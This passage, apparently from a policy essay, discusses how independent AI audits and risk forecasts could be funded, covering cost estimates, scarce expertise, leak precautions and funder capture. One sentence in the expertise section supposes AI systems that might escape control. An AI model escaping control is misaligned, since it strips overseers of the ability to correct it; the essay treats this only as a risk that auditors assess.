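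A higher level would also give forecasters better evidence about a developer's models and safeguards. But AVERI has taken donations from employees of AI companies, according to Fortune. METR's rules would forbid such donations if the employees worked at a leading company. Brundage sees the donors as insiders who want more accountability, and he may well be right, but they also own shares in the companies that AVERI wants auditors to examine.

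### Objections

The most common objection is cost. California's Government Operations Agency estimated that running an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The technology trade group CCIA has claimed that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure relies on CCIA's own assumptions and is mostly extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate also covers all state AI laws, so it is little help in estimating the cost of audits.

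Audits should cost large developers little relative to their revenue. A $2 million audit would cost 0.4% of revenue for a company just above the Illinois threshold, and 0.004% for one with revenue of $50 billion. Forecasts cost less than audits because they need fewer staff inside the company. Cost is a stronger objection to auditing small businesses, which the Illinois audit rule doesn't cover.

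Expertise is harder to buy, because few people can judge whether an AI system might escape control, and the developers employ many of them. If a levy fund had only three qualified firms to assign at random, it would have little choice, and the firms would soon get to know every developer well. The fund could divide the work by having accountants check whether a company followed its own procedures and leaving the technical questions to specialists. Generalist forecasters can also work from what these specialists publish. A steady levy would give people a reason to train for the job, though a fund that began next year would still face a shortage of specialists.

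Developers also worry about leaks, which could give rivals a training method or help someone build a weapon. The Illinois law therefore lets a developer restrict auditors' note-taking and require them to work on its premises. Assessors can also take precautions voluntarily. Apollo Research, for example, starts every new project at its strictest level of secrecy, and staff must justify any relaxation. These measures protect secrets from the public, but a rival could still learn something from an auditor who works for both companies. This is a reason to limit which staff can move between clients, and perhaps to keep the most sensitive technical details from all auditors.

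The hardest objection to answer is that any new funder can capture the assessor, as the developer did. A foundation worried about extinction may prefer alarming forecasts, a government may prefer convenient ones, and an industry can lobby the board of a levy fund. SB 813 already gives engineers from competing AI companies a place in the working groups that help set its standards.

Several funders are safer than one if they want different things. A forecasting body could take no more than a quarter of its money from any single source, publish each funder's share, and keep enough in reserve to operate for two years without its largest funder. The cap would give little protection if all the donors belonged to the same movement, because a finding that offended one might offend them all. A body funded equally by a levy, a government, an insurer and a foundation would be harder to bias, though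 dealing with funders would take more of its time.
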